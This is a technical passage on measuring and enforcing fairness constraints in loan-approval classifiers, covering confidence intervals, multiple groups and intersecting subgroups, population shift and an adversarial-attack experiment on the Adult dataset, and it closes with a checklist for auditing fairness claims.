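The interval is valid only if it is computed on people whose data the developer did not use to build the model. Training selects the classifier with the lowest loss among those that meet the limit on the training data. Reducing the gap usually reduces accuracy, so the selected classifier tends to have a training gap at the limit. If its true gap is 0.05, about half of all new samples will show a larger one. Training also tends to select classifiers whose gap is, by chance, smaller in the training data than in the population.

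Repeated testing has the same effect. Suppose a developer tries ten classifiers, each with a true gap of 0.08, and measures each on 1,000 people. Each classifier has about a 17% chance of showing a gap within 0.05. If the errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one will appear to pass.

A classifier sometimes meets a limit on its training data but breaks it on new data. The penalty method that Kliachkin and colleagues tested on the Virginia census data broke one of its limits only on the test data, whereas the impact ratios in Khatti and colleagues' experiments carried over to new people. Failure is more likely when a group is small, the model is flexible or the limit is tight.

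Barthakur and Chamon derive an error bound for constraints that require exact equality. The bound depends mainly on how flexible the model is, how many samples it has and how hard the constraints are to satisfy. A more flexible model can satisfy the constraints with a smaller increase in loss, but it needs more data to avoid overfitting. The theory also requires that the model could still meet the constraints if their targets moved slightly. The bound applies to the best achievable loss, so a developer still has to measure the finished classifier's gap.

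A practical remedy is to keep a separate test set and train to a stricter limit than the one that must be met. With 10,000 test applicants, the interval is about ±0.02, so a developer who needs to show that the gap is within 0.05 should aim for a gap well below 0.03. Seldonian algorithms have a built-in check that calculates a confidence bound on the violation from data set aside, and they return a model only if the bound is within the limit. With 1,000 people set aside and τ = 0.05, such an algorithm would usually return no model for the lender, which is correct when the data cannot show that the limit is met.

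### More than two groups

The protected group in the loan table might consist of several ethnic groups with quite different approval rates. Suppose its 400 members divide as follows, where group A is the unprotected group.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate | Gap from A | Gap from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 300 | 50% | – | −0.20 |
| B | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
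| C | 150 | 39 | 26% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| D | 50 | 11 | 22% | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The largest gap between any pair is 0.28, between A and D. Comparing each group with everyone else gives a smaller maximum, 0.21, because "everyone else" includes other disadvantaged groups. Averaging the gaps from A, weighted by group size, gives 0.20 again and hides D's larger gap. The largest pairwise gap, which Žliobaitė recommends reporting, is the safer constraint because it protects every group.

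The largest gap, between A and D, is also the noisiest, with a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.40. An analyst who makes all six pairwise comparisons should widen that interval, because each added comparison makes it more likely that a large gap will appear by chance. Even if the lender's true approval rate were the same for every group, the observed rates for A and D would differ by more than 0.05 about half the time. A single test of whether all four rates are equal avoids the multiple comparisons but does not show which group is worse off.

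Intersecting subgroups make the shortage of data worse. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and five age bands produce 40 subgroups, so 1,000 applicants average 25 per subgroup. A selection rate based on 25 people is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way. The lender would need at least 375 people in a subgroup to establish that its rate is within 0.05 of a known rate, or at least 15,000 people across 40 equal subgroups.

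Grazioso and colleagues define a separate group for every combination of attributes, so small subgroups at least remain visible. They note that Michael Kearns and co-authors instead weight each subgroup's disparity by its size, which reduces noise but protects small subgroups less. Group D's selection rate is 20 points below the overall 42%, but D makes up 5% of applicants, so its weighted disparity is only 0.01. The lender could refuse everyone in D and still meet a weighted limit of 0.05. A better approach is to publish each subgroup's rate with its interval and collect more data on the smallest subgroups.

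A lender that offers both cheap and expensive loans could approve 42% of each group but give the protected group mostly expensive loans. Grazioso and colleagues warn that merging several outcomes into one can hide such differences, so the test should cover each outcome an applicant can receive.

### Changes in the population

A classifier can also exceed its limit when it is used on a different population, even if its rules stay the same. Suppose the lender now approves 48% of high earners and 36% of low earners in both groups. Two-thirds of the unprotected group and a quarter of the protected group have high incomes, so the gap in approval rates is 0.12 × (0.667 − 0.25) = 0.05, exactly at the limit. If the lender uses the same classifier in a region where these shares are 80% and 20%, the gap rises to 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.072.

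Ding and colleagues, who built the Folktables datasets, adjusted an income classifier to satisfy equalised odds in one US state and then applied it in the others. The effects on accuracy and fairness were unpredictable. A test in one place or year is therefore weak evidence about another, however many people it includes.

### Deliberate attacks

Someone may also change the inputs on purpose. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested how this affects the gap between men and women on the Adult dataset. Their attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to a person's record in the direction that most increases the model's error. They let it change six numerical fields, including age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

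The table compares ordinary training, training on attacked records, and training on attacked records with a limit on the gap. Its figures are averages over three runs on test data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and on low earners, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model and training | Risk difference, no attack | Risk difference, attack | Balanced accuracy, attack |
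|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 0.190 | 0.239 | 64.1% |
| Logistic regression, attacked records | 0.185 | 0.192 | 71.9% |
| Logistic regression, attacked records and limit | 0.091 | 0.092 | 67.3% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 0.186 | 0.242 | 62.8% |
| Neural network, attacked records | 0.183 | 0.189 | 74.2% |
| Neural network, attacked records and limit | 0.100 | 0.096 | 71.1% |

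The attack widened the gap of the ordinary models by about five points. Training on attacked records prevented most of this increase but left the original gap. Adding the limit halved the original gap but somewhat reduced accuracy. The attack was designed to cause errors, so one designed to widen the gap might widen it more. It also changed numbers with no check that the altered records were realistic.

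Rivas and Frank set a limit of 0.015 on the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, so the difference itself could be as large as √0.015, or about 0.12. Because this limit applies to a surrogate for the gap in actual decisions, they measured that gap separately.

Reducing the risk difference also changed which sex had the higher true positive rate. Without an attack, the neural network trained on attacked records correctly identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8.7 points. With the limit, it identified the women more often, also by 8.7 points. For logistic regression, the gap went from 17.3 points in favor of men to 3.0 points in favor of women, though the 3.0-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

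Rivas and Frank explain the reversal with an identity that splits the risk difference into three parts:

risk difference = pᵤ × (TPRᵤ − TPRₚ) + (1 − pᵤ) × (FPRᵤ − FPRₚ) + (pᵤ − pₚ) × (TPRₚ − FPRₚ)

Here pᵤ and pₚ are the base rates of the unprotected and protected groups. For the original loan decisions, the parts are 0, 0.083 and 0.117, which sum to 0.20. The last part is positive whenever the unprotected group has the higher base rate and the classifier is better than guessing for the protected group. Closing the gap then requires a higher true positive rate, a higher false positive rate or both for the protected group. Readers cannot tell which of these happened from the risk difference alone.

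The tightest limit had a high price. It reduced the logistic regression's gap under attack to 0.0025, but balanced accuracy fell to 59.0%.

### Checking a claim that a constraint is met

Someone who reads that a classifier meets a fairness constraint can check the following:

- The report names the metric, its sign and its units, and measures actual decisions as well as any surrogate.
- The developer gives a reason for the tolerance other than a supposed legal limit of 5%.
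- The test uses people who played no part in training, tuning or choosing the model, and the report states how many models the developer tried.
- The whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance, not just the observed gap.
- The report gives the size and selection rate of every group, the largest gap between groups, and results for intersecting subgroups with their intervals.
- True and false positive rates appear beside the risk difference, where reliable labels exist.
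- The test population matches the people the classifier will judge, and the developer repeats the test as that population changes.
- The way the model uses the protected attribute is lawful where the developer intends to use it.
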